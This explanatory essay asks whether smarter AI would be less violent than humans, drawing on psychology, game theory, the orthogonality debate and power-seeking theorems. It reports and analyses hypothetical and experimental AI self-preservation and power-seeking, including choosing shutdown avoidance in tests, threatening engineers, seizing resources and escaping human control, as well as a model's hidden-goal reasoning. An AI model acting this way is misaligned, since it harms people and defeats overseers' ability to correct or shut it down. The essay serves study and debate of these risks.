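# Would smarter AI be less violent than humans?

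## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers and commentators disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will be less violent than humans as it matches and then passes human ability. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), and the scientists Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), see no reason why machines that never went through natural selection would have an urge to dominate. Others answer that a capable mind could do great harm without anger or hatred. The AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, treat the tendency in their title as a fact about humans that need not hold for all minds.

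### Three claims that travel together

The hopeful view contains three claims, usually presented as one. They need different evidence, and none implies the next. The claim of difference is that AI minds will differ from human minds in temperament. The claim of trend is that more capability brings less aggression. The claim of level is that AI will end up less violent than humans. In a 2026 opinion piece for Arab News, the political scientist Majid Rafizadeh raises all three. He suggests that AI need not inherit the drives that scarcity and tribal competition gave people, that the most intelligent people tend to be among the kindest, and that the future could therefore be far gentler than people fear. Rafizadeh poses much of this as a question and grants that catastrophe remains possible.

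Suppose a firm replaces the human guards at a warehouse with machines that never lose their temper. Each upgrade is better at spotting when breaking someone's arm would be an easy way to end a dispute, and the newest model injures more trespassers than the human guards ever did. Difference is true here, but trend and level are false. Now suppose the machines have a human guard's temper and bad eyesight, and strike anyone who seems to be reaching for a knife. Each upgrade sees better and strikes less often, but the newest still mistakes more phones for knives than a person would, so only trend is true. Finally, suppose the machines have a human temper and each upgrade picks more quarrels, but they have no limbs and can only shout threats through a loudspeaker. Level is true because they can't injure anyone, whatever their character. A chatbot similarly has no body, so a low count of injuries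 is weak evidence about what a system would do if it had more means to cause harm.

The claim of level also needs a human baseline, and human violence varies by period and age. According to estimates in Noba's *Aggression and Violence*, a psychology textbook chapter, murders in England fell from 24 per 100,000 people in the fourteenth century to 0.6 by the early 1960s. A machine that matched the medieval rate would therefore be forty times as murderous as one that matched the 1960s rate. Toddlers at free play are aggressive in about a quarter of their interactions, a higher rate than in any street gang. "Less violent than humans" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies which humans and which unit. A system that talks to a billion people could be less violent than humans per conversation but more violent in total per year.

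### Intelligence, aggression, violence and temperament

Intelligence has no standard definition. Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about seventy definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* and found that they commonly describe an agent that interacts with an environment, succeeds at some goal, and adapts to different goals and environments. They condensed these features into a definition that does not restrict what the goals are: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

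Some of the older definitions in the collection do restrict them, or come close. The psychologist George Stoddard listed "social value" among the marks of an intelligent act. Louis Thurstone wrote of a capacity to inhibit instinctive reactions, to the advantage of the individual as a social animal. Cyril Burt, by contrast, called intelligence "intellectual and not emotional or moral". The choice matters because a definition that includes social or moral qualities can make the claim of trend true by wording alone. Rafizadeh says openly that the intelligence in question is not the traditional kind. If gentleness is part of what the word means, a brilliant and brutal machine doesn't count as intelligent, but it is still dangerous. For machines, the word "capability", meaning how well a system achieves goals across many tasks, avoids the problem. For people, "intelligence" keeps its usual sense,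 the general ability to reason, plan, solve problems and learn quickly, which 52 experts endorsed in a joint statement that Legg and Hutter quote.

Psychologists mostly define aggression as behaviour intended to harm someone who does not want to be harmed. Noba's chapter explains that an angry feeling is therefore not aggression, because it is not behaviour. Neither is an accident, because the harm is not intended, or a dentist's injection, which hurts but is meant to help. Violence is aggression intended to cause extreme physical harm, such as injury or death, so screaming at someone is aggressive but not violent. For machines, it makes sense to count coercion as aggression too. A system that threatens to leak a person's secrets unless that person obeys is behaving aggressively, even though it does no physical harm.

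Temperament is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way, such as with hostility, fear or care. In people, aggressiveness is almost as stable over the years as intelligence, according to Noba. A machine's temperament is its pattern of behaviour across many situations, whether or not it has feelings.

### Hot aggression, cold aggression and indifference

Reactive aggression is an impulsive response to threat or frustration, such as punching a stranger for spilling a drink. Instrumental aggression, which psychologists also call proactive, is planned and a means to something else, such as breaking a shopkeeper's window to collect protection money. *Maladaptive Aggression*, a paper on children and adolescents, associates the reactive kind with strong emotion, high arousal and the fight-or-flight response, and the proactive kind with controlled behaviour, little emotion and low arousal.

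In *Two types of aggression in human evolution* (2017), the anthropologist Richard Wrangham adds that proactive and reactive aggression have different triggers, neural pathways, development and functions. He told the Harvard Gazette in 2019 that the same brain regions are involved in both types but are connected differently for each, so selection can raise one while lowering the other. Breeders can produce rats that are high in proactive and low in reactive aggression, which is fairly direct evidence that the two can vary independently in animals.

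Reactive and instrumental aggression should be even easier to separate in a machine. Reactive aggression needs some mechanism that turns threat or frustration into attack, and a designer can leave it out. Instrumental aggression needs only a goal, a prediction of how others will respond, and a plan in which hurting or frightening them helps. A capable system can predict and plan almost by definition. *Honor in the Wild*, a paper on honour and violence, describes self-control as having reduced reactive aggression in human ancestors while increasing their capacity for proactive, or instrumental, aggression, presumably because someone who can hold back an attack can also wait for a better moment to make it.

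The distinction between hot and cold aggression is less clear in practice than in theory. *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders*, a study of expert opinion, notes that both types occur in the same person and that researchers dispute any strict division between them. Revenge is hard to classify because it may begin in rage and proceed by careful planning. A machine without hot aggression would therefore also lack the cold aggression that starts from a grudge, but not the kind used for gain, as in a protection racket.

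Harm through indifference lacks the intention to harm that both kinds of aggression require. One test, which works for machines as well as people, is whether the plan depends on the harm. The racketeer's plan fails if the shopkeeper is not afraid. A mining company that poisons a river gains nothing from the illness of the villagers downstream, and its plan would work just as well if nobody lived there. By the usual definitions, the company has not committed aggression. Many worries about very capable AI concern harm of this kind, so a proof that such systems would be free of both hot and cold aggression would not address those worries.

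### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of the evidence on whether machines cooperate comes from one small game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), which its editors last revised in October 2025, tells it with two arrested robbers whom a prosecutor tempts to betray each other, and lists the arms budgets of military rivals among the situations people have used it to describe. Each player chooses to cooperate or to defect, the selfish move. With the usual payoffs, your score first and the other player's after it, the game looks like this:

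| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases. The other player can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

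Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice, because players can respond in later rounds to what the other did. Let *p* be the chance that there is another round after this one, which game theorists call the shadow of the future. Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect once and then defects forever. If you always cooperate, your expected total is 3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *p*). If you defect now, you get 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation gives the higher expected total whenever *p* is above one half. With a 90% chance of another round, the totals are 30 for cooperating and 14 for defecting; with a 20% chance, they are 3.75 and 5.25.

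A less drastic strategy, tit for tat, made the game famous. It cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It won both of political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, the second against 62 rivals, but came fourteenth of fifty in a rerun about twenty years later. When two players both use tit for tat, a single accidental defection starts a long exchange of retaliation. Over a long game with occasional errors, their average score per round falls from 3 to 2.25. A version that forgives a quarter of defections does much better, as long as errors stay rare.

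Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing strategy alone. If both know which round is the last, defection is best in that round. Cooperation in the round before therefore can't be rewarded, so defection is best there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People mostly ignore this argument until the last few rounds of a long game. According to the Stanford entry, several attempts to explain their success in cooperating trace it to limited knowledge or ability, which is a problem for the view that better reasoners make better partners.

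Defection in the game isn't the same as violence, since it can mean keeping a hat you promised to swap. Cooperation isn't always kind either, as when two firms cooperate on prices at their customers' expense. The argument from repetition also assumes that the players will meet again and can still punish each other, so it doesn't apply to a player strong enough to remove the other for good.

### Where a language model gets its dispositions

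Most experiments on AI behaviour study large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers build them in stages, starting with pre-training, in which a model practises predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of books, articles, code and forum posts. Suppose that in one story Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself. To predict how the story continues, the model needs a grasp of grammar and some representation of what David wants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pre-training therefore teaches a model to simulate a huge range of real and fictional characters, including vengeful and forgiving ones.

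Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists the usual methods: further training on curated conversations, rewards from a second model that has learned which answers people prefer, and training against a written specification. Anthropic's specification for its model Claude, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes the values and behaviour the company intends. *Open Character Training* (2025) is a small public example of this kind of training. Its researchers wrote a constitution by hand for each of eleven personas, trained models on pairs of better and worse answers, and then trained them on text in which the model reflects on its own character.

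Present evidence suggests that much of the human inheritance survives post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found internal directions that correspond to character traits within the first 0.22% of one model's pre-training, and the same directions still steered the model's behaviour after post-training. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict the choices of 208,021 participants in psychological experiments. Post-trained models did worse than their raw versions in nearly every comparison. The gap is small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, though it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations of the Qwen models. The study covered behaviour in general, and the gaps were largest in language and reasoning tasks, so it doesn't show whether post-training makes models gentler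 than humans.

Training text about AI also affects the choices a model makes. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of a small model from scratch, varying only what the training text contained about AI. They asked each copy to choose between a well-behaved action and a harmful or deceitful one that would serve many goals, such as avoiding shutdown. The standard model picked the bad action 45% of the time, which is close to chance and weak evidence of any leaning. When invented documents about AIs behaving well made up about 1% of the text, the figure fell to 9%, and it fell just as steeply on questions those documents had not covered. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the standard model still picked the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the other model. The models were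 far smaller than commercial ones, and the test measured their multiple-choice answers rather than their actions.

A language model is therefore not much like either a pocket calculator, which has no dispositions because nobody's behaviour went into it, or an animal, whose dispositions helped its ancestors to survive and breed. It had no ancestors that fought over food or mates, but it learned from the writing of humans, who did, and some of that writing is fiction. When researchers started Claude Opus 4 on a line of reasoning about hiding its secret goal, it supplied the goal of making paperclips, a common motive of runaway machines in stories about AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training would have rewarded such a goal. The absence of an evolutionary history, which the hopeful side cites, does not by itself prevent a model from acquiring evolved patterns.

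Whether the character a model presents accounts for everything the model does is an open question. On one view, the underlying network has aims of its own and only plays the assistant. On another, the network has no aims and runs the character much as an operating system runs a program, so all the goals belong to the character. Marks and colleagues do not choose between these views. They note that programs can learn superhuman chess and Go by trial and reward alone, with no human examples, so goal-seeking that doesn't come from human characters is possible. More post-training gives it more opportunity to develop. Post-training grew a great deal during 2025, and they saw no sign that year that thinking of models as characters had become a worse guide to their behaviour, but they consider it plausible that this will change.

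## Philosophical arguments about intelligence, goals and kindness

### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

Pinker's case against the fear of domineering machines has four steps. As Pinker put it in 2015, they run roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal.
2. The goal comes from somewhere else. A mind can be very clever and want very little.
3. People who want to dominate others got that wish from natural selection, which shaped the brain of one species of primate.
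4. Nobody needs to copy that brain to build a machine that drives a car or predicts an epidemic, so the machine has no reason to want to overthrow its makers.

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker explains why people readily assume that intelligence comes with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources. Human brains combine reasoning with these goals because they evolved by natural selection, which is a competition. People have never met a highly intelligent being without such goals, so they mistake them for part of intelligence itself.

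LeCun and Zador, in Scientific American, compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but don't make it want to fight. They also point out that female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Males and females are presumably about equally intelligent, so something else has to explain the difference, and LeCun and Zador suggest testosterone. The example also counts against the idea that intelligence makes an animal gentle, since the males are intelligent and still fight.

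In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published in 2022, Pinker argued that what counts as intelligent depends on the goal. A basketball play that is clever if you want to win is stupid if you are trying to lose. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that an all-purpose superintelligence is a fantasy. Aaronson replied that a simulated Einstein who thought a thousand times faster would surely count as a superintelligence. Pinker answered that speed would not have improved Einstein's politics, or those of Bertrand Russell. Russell's plan for world peace was for the United States, then the only nuclear power, to bomb the Soviet Union unless it submitted to a world government. Pinker used the example to show that people who are brilliant in one field may not be in another, but it also shows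 that a great logician with a humane aim can arrive at a plan for mass killing.

Aaronson and Pinker continued their debate a month later in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022). Pinker likened general intelligence to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars, which can rank existing cars but doesn't help anyone imagine a supervehicle. Aaronson thought people could recognise a mind as far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond an average person. Pinker later discussed related questions by email with the commentator Richard Hanania, who had written about diminishing returns to intelligence. If Pinker is right, "smarter" has no single meaning for machines, and researchers would need to test the claim that aggression falls with capability one ability at a time. Aaronson's view would still leave open what the accelerated Einstein would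 want.

In his 2015 essay, Pinker also predicted that human-level AI would probably never arrive, because nobody would have a lasting economic motive to build it. He added that progress was so slow that engineers would have plenty of time to fix problems along the way. This forecast is now outdated. His argument about goals doesn't depend on it, but some of his reassurance about AI did.

### The orthogonality thesis

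In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) starts from the same premise as Pinker but ends up far more worried. His orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, rather than as a step towards something else. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. On a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, nearly every point represents a possible agent. The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid might soon reduce its own intelligence.

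Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which is close to Pinker's definition. Bostrom's examples of possible final goals are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi forever, and making as many paperclips as possible.

Bostrom also compares machines with aliens. An intelligent alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about finding food, avoiding injury and protecting its offspring. If it came from a social species, it might also be loyal to its group, resent free-riders and worry about its reputation. A machine need not care about any of these things. It could lack rivalry, which Pinker finds comforting, but it could also lack parental love and loyalty. Humans evolved both ambition and pity, and a machine that did not evolve has no built-in reason to have either, however intelligent it is.

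Pinker finds it telling that so few people who predict disaster from AI imagine it developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to annihilate innocents. But by the argument in the same essay, AI would have no more reason to develop along female lines than along male ones. Women's reluctance to kill strangers also has an evolutionary history, and an AI built to make paperclips would have neither that reluctance nor male aggression.

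Such a machine could do harm through indifference, and Bostrom adds that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means to them, such as resources and survival. In a 2019 essay, Pinker argues that stories about such harm refute themselves, since they require a machine clever enough to rewire brains but foolish enough to flood a town because it was told to maintain the water level behind a dam. Intelligence, in his view, includes choosing well among conflicting goals and understanding what a speaker means.

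Pinker's reply explains why a very capable machine would know that the engineer did not want the town flooded, but not why it would care. A fraudster, for example, understands what customers want and uses that understanding to cheat them. The reply is also hard to reconcile with Pinker's own claim that goals are separate from intelligence. A machine can weigh human lives against the water level only if it values human lives, and if Pinker's claim is right, no amount of intelligence will make it value them.

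### Would a better reasoner discover morality?

Some philosophers reject the premise, shared by Pinker and Bostrom, that a mind's intelligence doesn't determine its goals. They think a mind that reasons well enough about what to do will discover what is right and do it. For this to be true, there must be moral truths that a reasoner can discover, and knowing them must motivate the reasoner to act on them. A burglar who sincerely agrees that burglary is wrong but still burgles houses gives some reason to accept the first condition and doubt the second.

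David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, so a fully rational mind could have any values at all. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if rationality grows with intelligence, then much more intelligent machines should also be much more moral. But rationality in Kant's sense may not grow with intelligence, because it may already include moral sensitivity, and a machine could be a superb planner without that.

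Bostrom designed the orthogonality thesis to hold even if Hume was wrong. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on Tuesday to avoid a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit thinks he is irrational, and Bostrom doesn't dispute this but notes that the man could still plan flawlessly. Similarly, even if moral truths motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a machine might plan brilliantly and yet lack whatever it takes to grasp them. Bostrom had already granted in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, while leaving its motives to its designers.

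Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the usual argument for catastrophe relies on two different senses of intelligence. That argument combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. They argue that such a machine would need general intelligence, meaning the whole range of human abilities and more, but that the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to serve a given goal. People with general intelligence can ask whether their goals are any good. Someone brought up to care only about counting sand could think it over and stop. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a mind far beyond ours could not do the same.

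*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), argues that a machine could reflect on its goal, but that reflecting would rarely change it. Suppose a machine built to make paperclips compares that goal with protecting ecosystems. Its present goal is the only standard it has, so it would judge both options by how many paperclips they lead to, and would nearly always keep making paperclips.

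An AI may sometimes have reason to change its own goal. In one of Häggström's examples, a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip-making machine switches to protecting ecosystems. If the machine agrees, the stronger AI promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The machine rewrites its goal because it calculates that this will result in more paperclips, not because of anything it has learned about morality.

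The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström replied that a machine that changed course for that reason would never have had making paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". Häggström later conceded that this argument is a little circular, because it assumes that a very intelligent mind can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what Müller and Cannon dispute.

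Häggström therefore sets out three conditions that must all hold for moral discovery to protect us from AI. There must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn what it is, and any such agent that knows it must feel compelled to follow it. The third condition could fail even if the first two held. If the true morality were the Ten Commandments, for example, a machine whose only goal is to win at Go could work out that killing everyone would break them without being motivated to refrain. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. If each had an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be one in eight. Häggström is sceptical that all three hold but doesn't rule it out.

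The fact that humans revise their goals fits both sides of this exchange. Müller and Cannon see it as a sign of insight. Häggström suggests that we do it because we are confused about what we want, and that the nearest human equivalent of the paperclip machine is an addict who robs his own mother to buy heroin. Either way, the argument that an agent will protect its goal works best for an agent with a single clear goal. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson says ChatGPT's goal might be to be friendly and helpful, to predict the next piece of text, both, or neither. A system whose goal is that unclear may be closer to the confused human than to the paperclip machine.

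In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) argues from the vagueness of goals. Even "make paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or whether a clip counts if it is too small to hold paper or if the machine has already turned all the paper and its potential users into clips. No programmer could settle every such case in advance, so a superintelligence would have to learn what its final goal is. Hume's view of reason seems to rule this out, because any standard the machine used to judge a candidate goal would turn out to be its real final goal. Petersen replies that the standard is coherence, the demand that beliefs and aims fit together, which has enough content to guide reasoning but too little to be a goal itself. Learning a goal would then be a kind of reasoning about goals, and ethics might enter through that reasoning.

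Petersen then returns to the man who doesn't mind pain on future Tuesdays, using a version by the philosopher Sharon Street. In Street's version, a woman named Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to find a way to force her future self to go, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. An agent that has to thwart its later selves is hardly planning rationally, so coherence seems to require some cooperation with them.

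The same reasoning would extend to other people only if the boundary between two agents is about as blurry as the boundary between a person today and that same person next week. A machine that saw a sharp boundary between itself and others could cooperate with every later version of itself and with nobody else. Petersen also reports an objection from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who thinks there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula, an emperor whose beliefs and plans all fit together and who aims to cause as much suffering as possible. Petersen was right that people would not write out the goals of advanced systems line by line, since language models get their goals from training. But the people who choose the training strongly influence what those goals have to cohere with.

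Even a machine that found the true morality and obeyed it might not be good for us. Suppose only pleasure matters, no matter who or what feels it. Häggström recounts Bostrom's argument, from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that an AI that believes this has strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it can reach into "hedonium", the arrangement that yields the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains use matter less efficiently by that measure, so the AI would kill everyone. Bostrom suggests, as a compromise, keeping the Milky Way for humans and other animals and using the rest of the reachable universe to maximize pleasure. A 2015 post on Oxford University Press's blog raises a religious version of this possibility, in which superintelligent machines discover a God or a cosmic purpose and freely abandon their earlier aims to serve it. Whether they would then be friendly depends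 on what the purpose is. Müller and Cannon accept that the true morality might call for human extinction, but think it would then be odd to keep calling extinction a risk.

### Why reflection makes some people kinder

Aaronson doubts the orthogonality thesis mainly on historical grounds. He accepts that a mind far beyond Einstein's could care only about paperclips, just as some enormously intelligent people care mostly about heroin. But he thinks it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence from good goals that much, so he proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" instead of orthogonality. He argues that education has helped people get what they want and also improved what they want, widening their sympathies and helping to end slavery. He adds that the more moral side in the Second World War attracted the better scientists, and won partly for that reason.

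The Second World War is a weak test because it was one event, Aaronson's list of Nazi exceptions includes Werner Heisenberg, and scientists on the winning side built the atomic bomb. It is also unclear whether education makes people more ethical. One commenter on a blog post called *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* had never imagined that academics believed college did this, and suggested testing the idea.

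Yudkowsky and Soares, on their website If Anyone Builds It, grant that at least some people grow kinder as they learn and reflect. They explain this by saying that human values already leaned that way. A first-order preference is something you want, and a second-order preference is something you want to want. A father who shouts at his children and wishes he were more patient has a second-order preference for gentleness. As he grows wiser, he gets better at becoming the man he already wanted to be. Education can have the effect Aaronson describes even if no general law links intelligence to goodness, because the people being educated already had some sympathy that it could widen.

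An AI whose only goal is to build tiny titanium cubes would get better at building them as it got smarter, but it wouldn't exchange that goal for friendship or justice, because it would then build fewer cubes. This repeats Häggström's paperclip argument and has the same limit, since real systems are unlikely to have one tidy goal. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this, and expect a large mixture of odd and sometimes competing drives, along with odd preferences about those drives. Reflection might then change such an AI a good deal, but towards something strange, and there is no particular reason to expect the change to resemble a person growing up.

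By the same reasoning, an AI could grow kinder as it grew smarter if it started with the right preferences about its own goals. Bostrom lists several situations in which an intelligent agent would deliberately change its final goals. In one of them, the agent wants to become the kind of agent that is motivated by compassion, and more intelligence would make it more compassionate.

### Models that learned from human writing

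Language models might have started with second-order preferences. Humans have recorded theirs largely in writing, in diaries, sermons, novels and apologies, so the characters a model learns to simulate include many who wish they were better. Developers can add more such preferences during post-training. This reply challenges the prediction that an AI's preferences will be strange, but not the titanium-cube argument that intelligence and goals are logically independent. That independence can't establish the prediction, which depends on what training produces.

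Bostrom foresaw something similar for software copies of human brains. Such a copy might inherit the original's motives and keep some of them even after upgrades had made it superintelligent. He still advised caution, because the copying or the upgrades could easily corrupt those motives. A language model copies human behaviour from text, which is less direct than copying a brain, so there is even more reason for caution.

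Human second-order preferences aren't all kind. A recruit may wish he were less squeamish about killing, and a gangster may be ashamed of having let a witness live. Human writing is full of people whose reflection led them to a crusade or a vendetta. Which preferences a model inherits depends on which of these characters its training strengthens. It also matters whether the model has the preference or can only describe it. A model may write a moving account of remorse even if remorse wouldn't affect how it would change itself if it could. Researchers could test this directly by letting models choose changes to their own character, then measuring whether the altered models were more or less aggressive than the originals.

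Häggström credits the philosopher Stuart Armstrong with a picture in which an AI's goals drift as it reflects, like a ball rolling over a landscape until it settles. The ball can settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis holds in full, but in only one place if every intelligent mind discovers the true morality and obeys it. An intermediate possibility is a landscape with several valleys, where the end point depends on where the ball starts. Training on human writing might start it at the top of a valley that leads to something recognisably decent. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect it to start somewhere else, and neither side can infer the shape of the landscape from the definition of intelligence.

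### What is possible and what is likely

Arguments like these are good at refuting claims that an outcome is inevitable. The orthogonality thesis, if true, refutes the claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine must be kind. Pinker's argument refutes the claim that it must be a tyrant. He writes in a 2019 essay that there is "no law of complex systems" that turns intelligent agents into megalomaniacs. Neither argument shows how often a real machine would turn out kind or tyrannical.

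Both sides have confused the goals an AI could have with the goals it is likely to have. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates three claims that people tend to confuse: that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal, that there is a substantial chance its goals would be unfriendly, and that intelligence tells you almost nothing about goals. The third claim implies near-certain doom if you also assume that an AI's goals are drawn at random from all possible goals, since very few of those are compatible with human survival. In a tiny poll for the post, 14 of 16 respondents took the orthogonality thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship, but when the question was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible.

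Bostrom states his thesis more carefully than many of the people who cite it. He says in a footnote that it concerns logical possibility, and does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any goal one liked, including one that respects humans. *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version. Armstrong begins by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as mathematical idealisations and as physically possible machines. The forum post's criticism is that he then argues only against the extreme view that every superintelligence designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. Someone who expects a strong tendency towards such goals, with exceptions, can accept everything Armstrong proves.

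Such a tendency could arise in several ways. It might be impossible, or very hard, to model how people behave towards each other without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. The easiest way to build advanced AI might be to copy or re-evolve minds like ours. The forum post gives most weight to a more ordinary possibility: nearly all developers want an AI that gets on with people, and building one may not be much harder than building any other kind. Developers don't pick an AI's goals at random, although they may fail to give it the goals they choose. According to the post, most of these routes could produce strong convergence in the short term but much less in the long run. The post argues that this may be good enough in practice, because friendly systems that came first would leave later AIs with goals such as maximizing paperclips little chance of taking over.

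## Formal models of when capable agents seek power or fight

### Taking power without anger

A machine could have good reason to seize resources or resist being switched off even if it felt no anger. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued this in 2008, and Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 alongside the orthogonality thesis. Their claim, called instrumental convergence, is that very different goals call for many of the same means. A machine built only to calculate the digits of pi will calculate more of them with more processors and electricity, and will stop if somebody unplugs it. If it took the electricity from a hospital, it would do harm through indifference. If it then threatened the engineer who came to unplug it, that would be instrumental aggression.

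The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that people conflate three increasingly strong claims: that power would help with most goals, that capable agents will probably pursue it, and that they will pursue it until they have permanently disempowered humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The pi machine has no other goals to restrain it, but an agent with several goals might want power and still not pursue it because doing so would sacrifice too much of what else it cares about.

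### A theorem about keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). A robot choosing between two branches, neither of which it can come back from, illustrates the idea. The left branch leads to a single end state, in which the robot is off for good. The right branch leads to a workshop, where it can settle into any of three end states: sorting bolts, painting chairs or polishing lamps. If the reward for each of the four end states is drawn at random from the same range, each has the same chance of being the highest, so the workshop is the best choice three times in four. The robot doesn't need to fear being off for this to hold.

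In this theory, power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues measure it by how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over the rewards it might have. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state's reward averages 0.5 and the best reward among the three workshop jobs averages 0.75, so the workshop gives the robot more power.

The result doesn't depend on that particular way of drawing rewards. Take any four different rewards, say 10, 4, 2 and 0. Of the 24 ways to assign them to the four end states, 18 put the 10 in the workshop. With 99 jobs in the workshop and random rewards, the robot would accept being off only one time in a hundred. The theorem generalises this to large networks of states. If one branch contains a relabelled copy of everything available in the other, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the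 first branch as the second, however much the agent cares about the future.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result to agents that don't choose perfectly, including any whose decisions depend only on the expected value of outcomes. The theorem doesn't show that agents that tend to stay switched on would also harm people. Thorstad says that Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at everyone else's expense. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) applies the prediction to trained systems only insofar as they optimise the reward used to train them.

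### Trained goals are not random draws

Thorstad's chief objection is that nobody shuffles an agent's values. Suppose you value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make you a robber. If you could also blackmail or murder her, most shuffles of your values would make you a criminal, yet having those options doesn't make you more likely to hurt her. A machine's goals come from training, and even quite poor training doesn't assign rewards to outcomes at random.

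He also offers a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single off state with a large set of harmless states that the robot can move between but never leave, such as different ways of counting sheep. With ten of these states and three jobs in the workshop, random rewards favour Dreamland ten times in thirteen. Anyone who trusts the counting argument should therefore conclude that we can make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland. If a clever robot would instead see that all ten states amount to much the same thing, then we can't predict what it will do by counting the states on each branch, here or in the original example.

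Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, considers what would follow if an agent's desires were random. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving one's own desires, which agrees with Bostrom. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds some tendency to keep options open, but that this needn't threaten people, because getting rid of humans would also close off options by leaving fewer others to interact with. Gallow concludes that you can't derive dangerous power-seeking without saying a good deal more about what the agent wants.

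Other philosophers dispute different steps in the argument. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can choose its means rationally without preserving its goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the leading accounts don't support the frightening conclusion.

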